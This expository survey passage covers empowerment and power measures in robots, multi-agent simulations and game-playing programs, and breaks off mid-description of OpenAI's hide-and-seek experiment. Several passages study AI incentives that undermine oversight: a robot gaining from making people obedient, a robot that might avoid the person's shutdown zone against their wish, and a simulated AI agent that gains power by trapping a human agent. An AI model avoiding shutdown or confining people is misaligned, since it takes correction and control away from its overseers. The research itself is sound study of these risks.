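One reason to reward a robot for a person's influence over it, rather than for its influence over the person, is that the robot then has to do the adapting. A person can affect a robot directly, by pushing it or coming within its shutdown distance, or indirectly, by doing something that the robot perceives and reacts to. The robot can strengthen this indirect influence by reacting more reliably. The robot's own indirect influence over a person depends on the person's reactions. Salge and Polani write that the robot cannot optimize these and that the person should not be burdened with doing so. "Cannot" is too strong, since a robot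 that learns could find out which noises make someone jump or train them to come when it beeps. But this strengthens the argument, because a robot rewarded for its influence over a person would gain from making the person more obedient.

The other reason is that when either the robot or the person gains control over where the robot goes, the other loses some. In the two maps for the shutdown robot, transfer from the person rises in the same area where the robot's own empowerment begins to fall, which is consistent with this. Rewarding the robot for its influence over the person would give it an incentive to take control away from them, while rewarding it for the person's influence gives it an incentive to hand control over. Later work on agents that share a physical system derives the limit this argument relies on.

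The same overlap creates a conflict within the proposal. On the ring, the transfer term attracts the robot while its own empowerment pushes it away, so the weights determine whether it stays where the person can stop it. Salge and Polani do not settle the weights. They reject always putting the person's empowerment first, because the robot could nearly always find some tiny gain for the person and would almost never get to the other two terms. They also imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth. Under a strict reading of Asimov's laws, the robot must avoid the scratch, even though losing all the robots would leave many people without help later.

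From this they conjecture that the person's empowerment, calculated over a sufficiently long horizon, might be enough by itself. The robot would keep itself in working order and respond to people because both increase what people can do in the long run. They did not simulate this. If the conjecture is right, the robot might also avoid the shutdown circle whenever its model predicted that the person would have more options with the robot running, even if the person wanted it off.

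### Responsive or useful

A person can stop the robot on the ring and steer the one that copies them. Both robots are responsive, but that doesn't necessarily make either useful. Salge and Polani say that the calculation does not depend on how well the robot's action matches the person's, as long as the robot responds consistently. A robot that steps left whenever the person steps right scores as well as one that copies the step. Salge and Polani expect people to learn such patterns and use their own movements as gestures to direct the robot. This seems reasonable for a simple reversal. After a few tries, the person knows to step right to send the robot left, and has lost only the time spent learning.

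Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which the person does not adapt. There are two possible goals, and an interface achieves the chosen one nine times in ten. They then swap the outcomes, so that pursuing either goal produces what the other should have produced. The outcome still carries 0.9 bits about the goal the person was pursuing, but the person's success rate falls from 90 percent to zero. Their measure runs from goals to events, whereas Salge and Polani's runs from movements to the robot's position, but both have this weakness because relabelling a channel's outcomes never changes its capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention one remedy from research on interfaces, which is to also reward consistent commands from the user, on the assumption that people give more erratic commands when an interface makes no sense to them.

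Learning the gestures does not help if the robot can do nothing the person needs. Suppose one program makes a robot respond to eight gestures with eight different dances, while another makes it fetch medicine in response to one gesture and phone a neighbour in response to a second. The dances allow up to 3 bits of transfer and the errands only 1, so the transfer term is higher for the dances. If the person can see the dances, the term for their own empowerment may not correct this, because it can also be higher for useless options, as with the board of seven switches.

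Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) studied artificial agents that learn to work in teams. In *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, they acknowledge that transfer empowerment "does not measure how this reaction looks, or even if it is good". They therefore add it to a reward for doing the team's task, and the task reward selects among the possible reactions. They also measure one agent's influence on another's next action, rather than on what the other perceives, so that influence counts only if it passes through the other agent's decisions. Under Salge and Polani's definition, which measures influence on perception, a robot that released its brakes and let people push it around would score well without reacting to anything.

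With the wrong sensors, the robot could earn the transfer reward just by watching the person, without the person influencing what it does. In the simulations, it perceives only its own position, so the person can influence what it perceives only by influencing where it is. If it had a camera and the calculation included the picture, the person's movements would change what the robot perceives even if they didn't change what it does. Salge and Polani note that if both parties could perceive everything, this transfer would equal the person's own empowerment, and designers would have to restrict the sensors to keep the two separate. They would keep them separate because they expect a bit of the person's own empowerment to be worth more than a bit of transfer.

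### What the robot would need to know

The choice of sensors also matters for the person's empowerment. The robot has to distinguish the person from their surroundings, know which actions they can take and have some model of what they perceive. A robot that models only the person's position will protect their freedom to move, but it may block their view of the television. Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that channel capacity also does not account for people's limited rationality or their ability to reach goals, and gives no way to combine the interests of several people.

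A robot that is still learning how people behave may at first avoid the people it needs to learn about, because its empowerment calculation treats the robot's ignorance the same as real randomness. Salge and Polani suggest that such a robot would need something like the socialization that animals and children go through.

In the Quanta Magazine interview, Salge said that his group had not put the method on a real robot mainly because of the computation it requires. The 2013 simulation took 6,250 runs to score a single starting position, looking only four steps ahead. Salge and Polani list several shortcuts, such as dropping action sequences that add little or estimating the capacity with neural networks. They also note that a calculation with every action fixed in advance cannot properly represent two agents reacting to each other, even though the transfer term is supposed to encourage such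 reactions.

*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020) describes a simulated robot trained to cross a space shared with five simulated people. Neural networks estimated the people's empowerment one step ahead. This empowerment made up three quarters of the weight in the robot's reward, and the rest was for reaching its destination without hitting anyone or coming uncomfortably close. The model represented each person's perception as a map of who was nearby and how they were moving, so the robot earned more reward by leaving the space around people open and predictable.

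| Robot | People's average travel time | Robot's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with people's empowerment | 9.1 s | 10.9 s |
| SARL, an earlier method without it | 10.7 s | 10.6 s |
| Robot that people cannot see | 9.1 s | 11.5 s |

The last row gives the people's travel time when they do not react to the robot at all. Their average travel time was the same with the robot trained with their empowerment, so on average it did not delay them. It arrived only 0.3 seconds later than the SARL robot, which had learned that people would get out of its way. Van der Heiden and colleagues also had 30 volunteers each steer one of the simulated people across the robot's path, and the volunteers rated the empowerment-trained robot's social behaviour highest.

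In this study, raising people's empowerment did help them reach their destinations, even though the empowerment term contained no information about those destinations. The task suits the method because someone walking through a crowd nearly always benefits from free space just ahead. The robot helped by staying out of the way, as in the part of the laser map close to the person. There was no laser for it to block, and its reward did not include transfer empowerment, so the study did not test whether people could stop or direct the robot.

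## When one agent's control costs another its own: pendulums, flocks and shared resources

Salge and Polani want people to influence a robot, not the reverse, partly because a person and a robot cannot both decide where the robot goes. Information theory limits how many bits of control two agents can have over one outcome, but empowerment calculations can appear to exceed this limit.

### One light, two switches

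A staircase light often has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flicking either one turns the light on or off. If the switch positions A₁ and A₂ are each 0 or 1, the light is on (X = 1) when they differ, so X = A₁ XOR A₂.

Suppose two people set the switches without seeing each other. What their actions together reveal about the light splits into two parts:

I(A₁; X) + I(A₂; X | A₁) = I(A₁, A₂; X) ≤ log₂ |X|

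The first term is what the first person's action reveals about X by itself. The second is what the other person's action adds for someone who already knows the first person's action. Their sum cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about X, which is at most log₂ of the number of values X can take. The light has two values, so the two people have at most 1 bit to divide between them.

The same limit holds for I(A₁; X) + I(A₂; X) if the two choices are independent. In that case, knowing one choice never reduces the information the other carries about X, so I(A₂; X) is never larger than I(A₂; X | A₁). Without independence, the simpler sum can exceed the limit. Suppose two committee members always vote alike, for and against equally often, and a motion passes only if both support it. Either vote reveals the result, so each carries 1 bit about it, and the sum is 2 bits because it counts the same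 bit twice.

If either person never touches their switch, the other has 1 bit of empowerment over the light. These two capacities add up to 2 bits, twice the limit, because each calculation assumes that the other person does nothing. If both choose at random, each is noise to the other, so each action by itself gives 0 bits of information about the light, although the two actions together determine it completely. A designer who adds up several people's empowerments, each calculated with the others doing nothing, will therefore overestimate how much control they have together.

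Communication engineers met this problem when several senders shared one receiver, an arrangement called a multiple-access channel. *Network information theory for classical-quantum channels* (2012) credits Ahlswede and Liao with working out exactly which combinations of rates the senders can achieve. For channels that add the inputs together, as the staircase light does, *New Bounds for the Capacity Region of the Finite-State Multiple Access Channel* (2008) gives the limit on the total rate as log₂ q minus the entropy of the noise, where q is the number of possible outcomes. The cart that two agents push around a ring of four cells is another such channel. Its limit is 2 bits if the cart always goes where the pushes send it. If it slides one cell too far one time in ten, the limit falls to 1.53 bits, however the agents divide it.

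Capdepuy and colleagues applied this theory to agents in 2012, describing the world as a "choke point" that everyone's actions must pass through before reaching anyone's sensors. They asked whether agents could overcome the limit by coordinating. In one example, two agents each contribute 0 or 1, and only the sum is visible. If both choose at random, the sum is 1 in half of cases, and their actions carry 1.5 bits. If a shared signal leads them to match two times out of three, the sums 0, 1 and 2 become equally likely, and the figure rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In the researchers' searches of small channels, coordination never more than doubled the combined information. But the gain disappears when the information already in the shared signal is excluded. Coordination can also let agents take turns, so each has full control part of the time.

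### Dividing or enlarging the outcome

Giving each floor its own lamp and switch would end the competition over the staircase light. The two lamps have four combinations, which allows 2 bits, and each person controls one bit whatever the other does. Adding options can also raise the limit. Two people who jointly choose one of four rooms for a meeting have 2 bits to divide, and if a new door opens onto four more rooms, they have 3. They still compete over the choice, but both can have more control than before.

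Whether agents share an outcome can depend on where they stand. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents on a row of tiles and calculated their combined control over both positions after one move. Each agent could step left, step right or stay, but the two could not occupy the same tile. With two free tiles between them, they had 3.17 bits, or log₂ 3 each, the same as if each were alone. This fell to 2.92 bits with one free tile between them and 2.5 bits when they were side by side.

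Physical obstruction does not always reduce empowerment. When the agents could only step left or right, they still bumped into each other, but the total was 2 bits at all three distances. Each agent's two actions led to two separate groups of outcomes, so neither agent lost any information.

Information about the other agent may also be something both can have. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv put two agents on an 8-by-8 grid whose edges wrapped around. The agents had rigid bodies, some of them L-shaped, and a move failed if it would make the bodies overlap. Each agent sensed its own position and between 0 and 6 bits of the other's. Both had more empowerment the more they sensed of each other, but the extra information made no difference in a version where they could pass through each other.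 Larger bodies raised empowerment up to a point, beyond which the agents obstructed each other too much.

The gains were tiny, with every value below 0.02 bits. The sensors were noisy, and the calculation made each agent choose its actions with the same probabilities wherever it was. Sharing positions raised both agents' empowerment, but at least some of the increase was probably influence over each other. An agent that can block its neighbour and see the result has an additional effect to perceive, much as an agent gains from seeing a box that it can push.

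The same paper simulated 1,000 agents on a 100-by-100 grid, each sensing only how many others were in the 7-by-7 square around it. They moved toward whatever counts had given the most empowerment so far, and the program recalculated these empowerment values after every million moves. Dense clusters formed, some with a ring of agents around them like a membrane, and later broke up or changed shape. In a related experiment where agents moved at random, empowerment was highest at an intermediate density. Agents had few neighbours to sense when the grid was almost empty and could hardly move when it was packed.

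### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

Shah and colleagues studied agents that each want to control an outcome of their own but cannot avoid disturbing one another. Their method models each agent as trying out many small motions within a fixed limit on total power. It allocates that power to the motions that affect the agent's own sensor most clearly, given the disturbance from everyone else. Because this disturbance comes from the other agents' trial motions, each agent's best choice depends on the others' choices. The program updates the agents in turn until none can gain by changing its own trial motions alone, a condition called a Nash equilibrium.

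Suppose two agents disturb each other fully, so that each one's signal counts as noise for the other, and the sensor noise is 1. By the one-dimensional formula ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise), two agents with signals of strength 3 have 0.40 bits each, compared with 1 bit if each were alone. If one agent's strength rises to 15, it has 1.12 bits and the other falls to 0.12.

The trial motions only score states. When an agent chooses its actual move, it assumes for that moment that the others do nothing.

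In the first experiment, two agents each turned their own pendulum at the hinge, and an elastic tendon joined the pendulums' tips. Each agent sensed only its own pendulum's angle and looked 1.3 seconds ahead. An agent has high empowerment when its pendulum is balanced upright, because a slight push decides which way it falls, whereas gravity undoes a slight push to a hanging pendulum.

When both agents were selfish and one was much stronger, the strong one usually swung up and stayed upright, while the tendon held the weak one back. When they were about equally strong, both could stand upright, but each usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent. No selfish agent with less than about 0.5 units of torque reached the top.

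Both pendulums can therefore stand upright at once, but one agent's control over its own angle partly reduces the other's. The strong agent's objective did not include its partner's angle, yet it still confined the partner because the two were unequal in strength and joined by a tendon. In the dungeon game, by contrast, the adversary blocked the player's way only when its objective gave negative weight to the player's empowerment.

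Shah and colleagues then changed only the right-hand agent's objective, making it altruistic toward the left-hand one. The left-hand agent, still selfish, now reached the top at many settings where it could not have done so alone, because the tendon that had previously held a weak agent down now helped to lift it. The stronger the helper was, the less strength the left-hand agent needed.

The experiment does not show whether the weak agent would stay up if its helper stopped. If it needs a strong pull only to swing up, a short period of help gives it lasting control. But if it also needs the pull to stay up, the help has made it dependent, and a horizon of 1.3 seconds would not reveal this.

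### A flock that splits in two

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock, using a standard model in which each agent moves at constant speed and tends to turn toward the average heading of its neighbours. They extended the model to let agents steer. Each agent sensed only its own heading, so its empowerment was its control over its own direction.

Without steering, the 125 agents soon all headed the same way, and their average empowerment fell steadily. When each agent steered to maximize its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. Selfish steering gave the average agent more control over its direction than following the others would have, and it did not produce a dominant agent and a weak one.

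In a flock of 100, one agent was the leader. It remained selfish, while all the others steered to raise its empowerment. The leader's empowerment increased, and it flew in the opposite direction to the others, which lined up with one another. A possible reason is that the pull toward the neighbours' heading works like gravity on the pendulum. Flying directly against them would then be like balancing upright, where a slight turn to either side grows.

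The followers gave up their freedom to choose their direction to provide this. Their objective was to empower, but it counted only one agent and left out what the other 99 lost. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) reports a comparable loss for bystanders when an assistant serves one person.

The limit on shared control also mattered mainly among neighbours, because most members of the flock had practically no effect on most others. The average coupling between agents less than 1.76 units apart was about 730 times as strong as between agents 1.76 to 3.52 units apart.

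The result depends on what the agents perceive. Shah and colleagues contrast it with earlier simulations by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents saw their neighbours through a simple retina and tried to keep as many different views as possible available to them. Those agents flew together in the same direction. They had a reason to stay with the group because they valued what they might see, whereas agents that value control over their heading have a reason to resist the group's pull.

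### Three agents and one supply of food

Agents can also compete for food, since what one eats is gone for the others. Guckelsberger and Polani (2014), in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, simulated three selfish empowerment maximizers sharing a store that holds at most 12 units. On its turn, an agent either eats 2 units or idles. A satisfied agent that misses a meal becomes in need, and it dies if it misses the next one too. Each agent perceives its own condition and the level of the store, but not the other agents.

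Guckelsberger and Polani measured scarcity over eight rounds on a scale from 0, where all three agents can eat every round, to 1, where there is no food. To forecast the store's level, each agent also had to guess how often the others would eat. The experimenters set its initial guess to either every round or only about half the time. An agent slowly corrected its guess when the store did not change as expected.

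With no scarcity, agents that expected greedy peers and looked at least two rounds ahead always ate. Idling would have filled the store and made its lower levels unreachable, leaving fewer distinguishable futures. With mild scarcity (0.25), a full store offered more futures than an empty one, so agents preferred to keep it high. Agents that expected their peers to show restraint ate when there was plenty and saved when the store ran low, and they started saving earlier if they looked further ahead.

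At a scarcity of 0.75, the store starts full and never refills. It holds six meals, but three agents need twelve to survive eight rounds. An agent that expects greedy peers and looks six rounds ahead has zero empowerment in every state, because all its possible actions lead to the same outcome. It has no basis for choosing between eating and idling, and may starve itself while food remains. Guckelsberger and Polani call this long-term "helplessness". An agent that expects its peers to show restraint has up to 0.64 bits of empowerment at the same horizon. With a horizon of four rounds, it has up to 1.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for an agent that expects greed.

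Across 21,600 simulations, the agents' initial guess made little difference to how many were alive after eight rounds but a substantial difference after four, because restraint delayed deaths that the supply made unavoidable. At scarcities above 0.47, agents that expected restraint were much more likely to survive four rounds, and at 0.75 all three did so even when they looked only one round ahead.

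These agents left food for each other without any reward for doing so. Each agent saves food for its own future, which is worthwhile only if it expects the others not to eat what it leaves. The objective gives it no reason to keep the others alive. Guckelsberger and Polani note that one agent's death may raise the survivors' empowerment, since more food remains. In this simulation an agent could affect the others only by eating. If it could also have attacked them or shut them out, the same objective might have led to much less peaceful behavior.

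### Power as the reward one could get

Empowerment counts all distinguishable outcomes equally, but agents usually compete over the outcomes they want. Stavrianos, supervised by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, defined a player's power in a multiplayer game, written POWER, as the highest reward the player could expect if everyone else kept to their current strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have.

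In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so one player's gain is the others' loss. Stavrianos proved that the players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium. This is because a player's best reply earns at least as much as its actual strategy, and the actual rewards add up to c. The rewards from best replies therefore add up to at least c, with equality only if every player is already playing a best reply.

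The staircase light is such a game if the person upstairs wants it on, the person downstairs wants it off, and whoever succeeds earns 1. If both switches stay in known positions, either person could succeed by choosing the right position for their own switch, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. Each maximum assumes that the other person does not respond, as with the separate empowerments. If both choose at random, neither can succeed more than half the time, and the sum falls to 1.

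As a result, total POWER can be greater when everyone plays badly. In a chess game between two beginners, both have the power to win because either could beat the other by playing perfectly, though only one can actually win. As the players improve, they have fewer of each other's mistakes to exploit. Total POWER is therefore a poor measure of how well off the players are.

The two measures also give different results for the random switches. Each person has 0 bits of control over the light but a POWER of one half, because the light is in the state they want half the time.

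If both people want the light on, they have no reason to compete. A follow-up, *Game Theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility*, mentions a partial result that POWER is not scarce in games where all players receive the same reward. It proposes that, more generally, scarcity depends on how well the players' goals agree.

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a different reward-based measure. It defines the power of j over i as the reward that i would lose, now and later, if j acted to hurt i for one step and then went back to normal. This can differ from transfer empowerment. For example, someone who can move a person among four equally pleasant rooms has 2 bits of transfer empowerment over them but no power in this sense, while someone who can only lock or unlock the person's pantry has at most 1 bit but could do real harm. If all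 of j's actions are equally bad for i, j also has no power over i, because i would lose the same reward whatever j did.

### Grids where agents' goals vary

Gridworld experiments tested how two agents' POWER depends on how closely their goals agree. Agent H, standing for a human, first learned to pursue many randomly chosen goals. Agent A, standing for an AI that learns much faster, then learned to pursue its own goals while H's behaviour stayed fixed. The experimenters calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and measured how the two were correlated. A negative correlation means that positions that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less.

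On a 3-by-3 grid, the two agents' POWER had a correlation of 1 when their goals were identical. H even had slightly more POWER when A was in the centre and H was in a corner than when they swapped places, because A was better placed to pursue what they both wanted. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5, even though they could pass through each other. It rose to zero only when their goals were somewhat aligned, with a correlation of about 0.2 between their rewards.

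Much of this is explained by how the experimenters chose the goals. They assigned a random reward to each combination of the two agents' positions, so H's reward depended on A's position as well as its own. The pair of positions was a shared outcome, like the light with two switches. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, agents that could pass through each other would have had nothing to compete over.

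Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells, kept their goals unrelated, and barred them from occupying the same cell. They also varied how much the agents valued the future. Short-sighted agents counted a reward one step later at 10 percent of its value, and far-sighted agents counted it at 99 percent.

| Agents | Correlation when they can overlap | Correlation when they cannot |
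|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule made conflict milder for short-sighted agents, because standing next to each other now took a move away from both, so both did better at a distance. It made conflict worse for far-sighted agents. A had its highest POWER, and H had very low POWER, when H was in the maze's dead-end corridor and A was close enough to block the exit. A was not rewarded for trapping H, but a trapped H could do less to move the pair away from the combinations of positions A wanted.

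The set-up favours A, because H never learns to avoid the corridor. The experiment also measures how valuable positions are rather than how often A would block the exit in practice. Blocking became advantageous fairly abruptly as the experimenters made the agents more far-sighted, once A valued a reward one step away at somewhat more than 90 percent of an immediate one. Harris and simonsdsuo had not expected such a sudden change. A designer who tested only short-sighted agents in this maze would have concluded that solid bodies make agents easier to coexist with.

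## Reducing the opponent's moves in board games and competitive play

In chess, Othello and many other board games, one player's win is always the other's loss. Programmers have long used the rule of thumb that a player in such games should have many moves available and leave the opponent few. The rule compares the two players' mobility, which is nearly the same as empowerment over a single move.

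### Mobility in bits

In a game without dice or hidden cards, each move has exactly one result, so a player with m legal moves that all lead to different positions has log₂ m bits of one-step empowerment. If White has m_W moves and Black would have m_B if it were Black's turn, then

E_W − E_B = log₂ m_W − log₂ m_B = log₂ (m_W / m_B)

The difference in empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the two players' mobilities. Doubling one's own moves or halving the opponent's increases the difference by one bit.

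In Othello, players take turns placing a disc so that it traps opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of their own colour. The trapped discs change colour, and the player with more discs at the end wins. Black starts with four moves (2 bits), which are mirror images of each other. After Black plays on the square d3, White has three replies (1.58 bits).

| White's reply | Black's moves | White's moves, if it were White's turn | White's lead in bits |
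|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (c3) | 4 | 5 | 0.32 |
| Parallel (e3) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Perpendicular (c5) | 5 | 4 | −0.32 |

A White player who relied on these counts would rank the diagonal reply first, the parallel reply second and the perpendicular reply last. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* (Rosenbloom, 1982) reports that expert Japanese players used the diagonal and perpendicular openings but not the parallel one. The player's first choice would therefore match expert play, but the second would be a reply the experts avoided.

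### Do more moves win games, or do winners have more moves?

Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, compiled some of the earliest statistics on mobility by counting legal moves in games between chess masters. In 78 games that one side had won by the 40th move, the eventual winners had more moves on average than the losers, and the gap widened as the games went on.

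He then took 380 games in which the two sides were level in material (the value of their pieces) at move 20. He scored a White win as 1, a draw as 0 and a Black win as −1, and measured White's lead in mobility, M, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average result was close to 0.086 + 1.658M. The scale suggests that M is the difference between the two move counts divided by their sum. If so, White's expected result with 33 moves to Black's 27 is 0.25. In Slater's data, being a pawn ahead at move 20 was worth 0.27. This version of M depends only on the ratio of the counts, so it ranks positions in the same order as the difference in empowerment.

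Predictions for single games were much less reliable. Random guesses would have received 89 penalty points per hundred games, which matches a scheme of one point for confusing a win with a draw and two for confusing a win with a loss. Ranking the games by mobility reduced the penalty to 63 points, and ranking them by both mobility and material reduced it to 55.

Slater suggested that a computer might play tolerable chess by maximizing its lead in mobility over a series of moves, if it also handled immediate threats. MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing were sceptical in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*. Turing compared the idea to studying the laundry of successful men and concluding that the way to get ahead is to send more shirts to the wash. Slater answered that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of an advantage. This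 makes it less likely that mobility is only a by-product of winning, but it doesn't show that aiming for mobility wins more games.

Experiments by Beal and Smith suggest that search by itself produces some preference for mobility. A chess program normally looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. Beal and Smith replaced these scores with random numbers, and the program still played better the further it looked ahead. Levene and Fenner discuss these experiments in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*.

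Mobility, the number of moves a player has available, could explain this. Suppose each position gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program. With one possible reply, the program can expect a score of 1/2. With two replies it can expect 1/3, and with nine only 1/10, because the opponent is more likely to find a low score among more replies. The program therefore tends to choose moves that leave the opponent few replies, even though its scoring doesn't count them.

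### Othello programs that counted moves

Rosenbloom's Othello program, Iago, originally valued discs only by the squares they stood on. In June 1980 it came fifth of eight in a tournament and lost to both human entrants. One was the world champion, Hiroshi Inoue, who at one point made six moves in a row because Iago had no legal reply. In January 1981 a new version that took mobility into account won all eight of its games at another tournament. Halfway through one game, its opponent had 32 discs to Iago's 2 but few good moves left, and Iago won 51 to 13.

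The new version scored mobility as

1000 × (p − o) / (p + o + 2)

where p and o are counts of the moves open to the program and its opponent, with extra weight for squares that only one of them can use. With plain counts, a lead of 4 moves to 1 scores 428 and a lead of 15 to 11 scores 142, although the second is larger by subtraction. Rosenbloom wanted this because taking moves from an opponent who has few left matters more. Empowerment gives the same ranking, with leads of 2 bits and 0.45 bits.

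Iago also estimated future mobility by counting the opponent's discs next to empty squares, which it might trap later. In a world championship game that Rosenbloom analysed, this count peaked before every lead in legal moves. Counting these discs was a substitute for looking more moves ahead and took less computation.

Even so, Iago's evaluation gave more weight to secure edges and corners than to mobility. At move 25 the weight on edges and corners was 468, compared with 100 for current mobility and 99 for future mobility. A disc in a corner can never change colour. Restricting the opponent's moves was largely a way of getting corners, because a player who runs short of moves may have to give them away.

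Rosenbloom did not test how much mobility contributed on its own. Between the two tournaments he also changed how the program judged edges and moved it to a different computer, so the improvement from fifth place to first cannot be credited to mobility alone.

Counting moves was also slow, taking about 3.4 milliseconds per player at each position, compared with half a millisecond for everything else in the evaluation. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) describes how Buro's program Logistello avoided the count. It looked up the arrangement of discs along each line, edge and corner in tables and added the values it found. The patterns along rows, columns and diagonals captured mobility indirectly. Buro fitted about 1.2 million of the table values to several million positions from games the program had played against itself.

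The Othello program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 in 1997. Its developer, Michael Buro, lists mobility among the most important features of an Othello position because a player with few moves is more likely to lose a corner soon.

### From Amazons to 695 games

In some games, such as the Game of the Amazons, the first player who cannot move loses. On each turn, a player moves a piece like a chess queen and then fires an arrow that permanently blocks a square. Late in the game, the arrows divide the board into separate regions, and each turn uses up one square. The number of squares in a player's own region is then roughly the number of turns that player has left, so territory measures mobility over a long horizon.

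*Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (Cohen-Solal, 2020) uses the winner's territory as the score when training programs to play Amazons, and proposes a reward based on mobility for other games. The winner receives its average number of available moves per turn divided by the loser's, the loser receives the negative of that value, and a draw is worth zero. Every win therefore scores above every draw or loss. A program trained this way learns to prefer wins in which the opponent had few available moves, but unlike the dungeon adversary that healed the player in the lava, it has no reason to keep restricting an opponent instead of beating it.

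In a much broader test, Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues (2021) had game-playing programs compete against each other at 695 board games (*General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions*). Each program followed one simple rule and looked two moves ahead. Programs that preferred having more legal moves won 57.75 percent of the time on average, compared with 62.09 percent for those that preferred having more pieces and 48.52 percent for those with no preference.

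These programs pursued mobility directly and it helped, which bears on Turing's objection. The benefit was modest, though, and depended on the game. Mobility was the best single rule in 65 games, while preferring *fewer* moves was the best in 13. A method that chose a rule for each game based on a description of how to play it would have won about 71 percent of the time. A designer who knows the game can therefore do considerably better than one who always maximizes options.

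### Why fewer moves can be enough to survive

Mobility fails most clearly as a measure of advantage when a player would rather not move at all, which chess players call *zugzwang*. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e6, and Black has only a king on d8. If it is Black's turn, Black has two legal moves, and both let the pawn advance and become a queen. If it is White's turn, Black can hold a draw. In the main line, the pawn advances with check, Black's king steps in front of it, and White can protect the pawn only by leaving Black with no legal move, which is a draw by *stalemate*.

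So Black loses with two moves available and draws with none. Counting moves also gives zero bits of empowerment both when Black has one forced move and when it has no move, although the results can be very different. If Black is to move in the first position and steps to e8, the pawn advances and Black has a single legal move, which loses.

The mistake can turn a win into a draw. If White has a king and queen against a lone king on a8, placing the queen on b6 usually leaves Black without a legal move. A program that looked one move ahead and minimized the opponent's mobility would favor this move and miss an easy win. Slater noted that checkmate and stalemate both reduce a player's freedom to zero, and differ only in whether the king is under attack.

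What happens to a player without a legal move depends on the rules:

| Game | Result of having no legal move |
|---|---|
| Chess, king under attack | Loss |
| Chess, king not under attack | Draw |
| Othello | The player passes, and the game ends if neither side can move |
| Amazons | Loss |

Many of a player's available moves can also be worthless. In a game against a program called Aldaron, Iago had eleven moves, or 3.46 bits, but seven of them immediately gave away a corner. Counting only the other four would have given 2 bits. Iago rated its position as good until it searched far enough ahead to find the trouble. Aldaron could have won 34 to 30, and Iago won by that score only because Aldaron made a mistake near the end.

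Sacrifices cause the opposite error, since a player may give up something valuable for a better position later. Iago gave up three corners in its 51–13 win. In chess, giving up a piece also removes all of that piece's moves, so counting moves right afterwards can make a winning sacrifice look like a blunder. The statistician I. J. Good made this kind of objection to Slater, arguing that mobility might be enough for judging quiet positions but not for sequences of forced moves, which a program has to work out to the end.

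In a game of pure opposition, removing one of a player's moves and leaving everything else unchanged cannot help that player if they play perfectly, because they could have ignored the move anyway. The exception is the last remaining move, whose removal can turn a loss into a stalemate. In zugzwang, Black would benefit from the extra option of passing. Counting moves is misleading because it gives every move the same value and compares positions that differ in much more than the number of moves.

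### After programs learned to evaluate positions

For years the chess program Stockfish evaluated positions by adding up hand-written scores, including one for mobility. Its developers added a neural network in 2020 and later removed the hand-written scores, so programmers no longer have to decide how much mobility is worth. The network may still learn to value something like mobility.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used six hand-written scores from an old version of Stockfish to predict how DeepMind's AlphaZero judged positions at different stages of training. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Material became useful for prediction after about 16,000 of the million training steps, and mobility, threats and king safety from about 32,000.

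This shows that AlphaZero's judgements came to agree partly with a human measure of mobility, but the network may be computing something that usually rises and falls with the number of moves rather than counting them. *Space*, the measure of how much territory a side controls, had a fairly low weight in the prediction, possibly only because mobility already carried most of the same information. Slater had found that one version of space correlated with mobility at 0.83.

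AlphaZero's opening moves also show how empowerment and effective empowerment differ. White always has 20 possible first moves in chess, or 4.32 bits of empowerment, and the untrained network preferred them all about equally. After training, its preferences in three separate runs carried 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, which is its effective empowerment if it draws its first move from those preferences. McGrath and colleagues found the opposite trend among people, a rise from 0.33 bits in recorded games before 1800 to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. Both became stronger, the program as it discarded bad moves and people as they discovered more good ones.

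Some of what AlphaZero learned is harder to reduce to a count of available moves. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes chess ideas extracted from the program and taught to grandmasters. One idea concerned control of the centre and more active pieces. Both are close to mobility, but AlphaZero pursued them through unusual manoeuvres, so a higher move count was at most part of what there was to learn. The grandmaster who studied this idea improved by two puzzles out of four.

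### Hiders that locked everything away

The programs described so far either had a built-in measure of mobility or played a game where moves are the main resource. The agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment had neither, but still learned to take options from their opponents. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither side received any reward for touching objects.

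Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game, which gave the hiders a head start.

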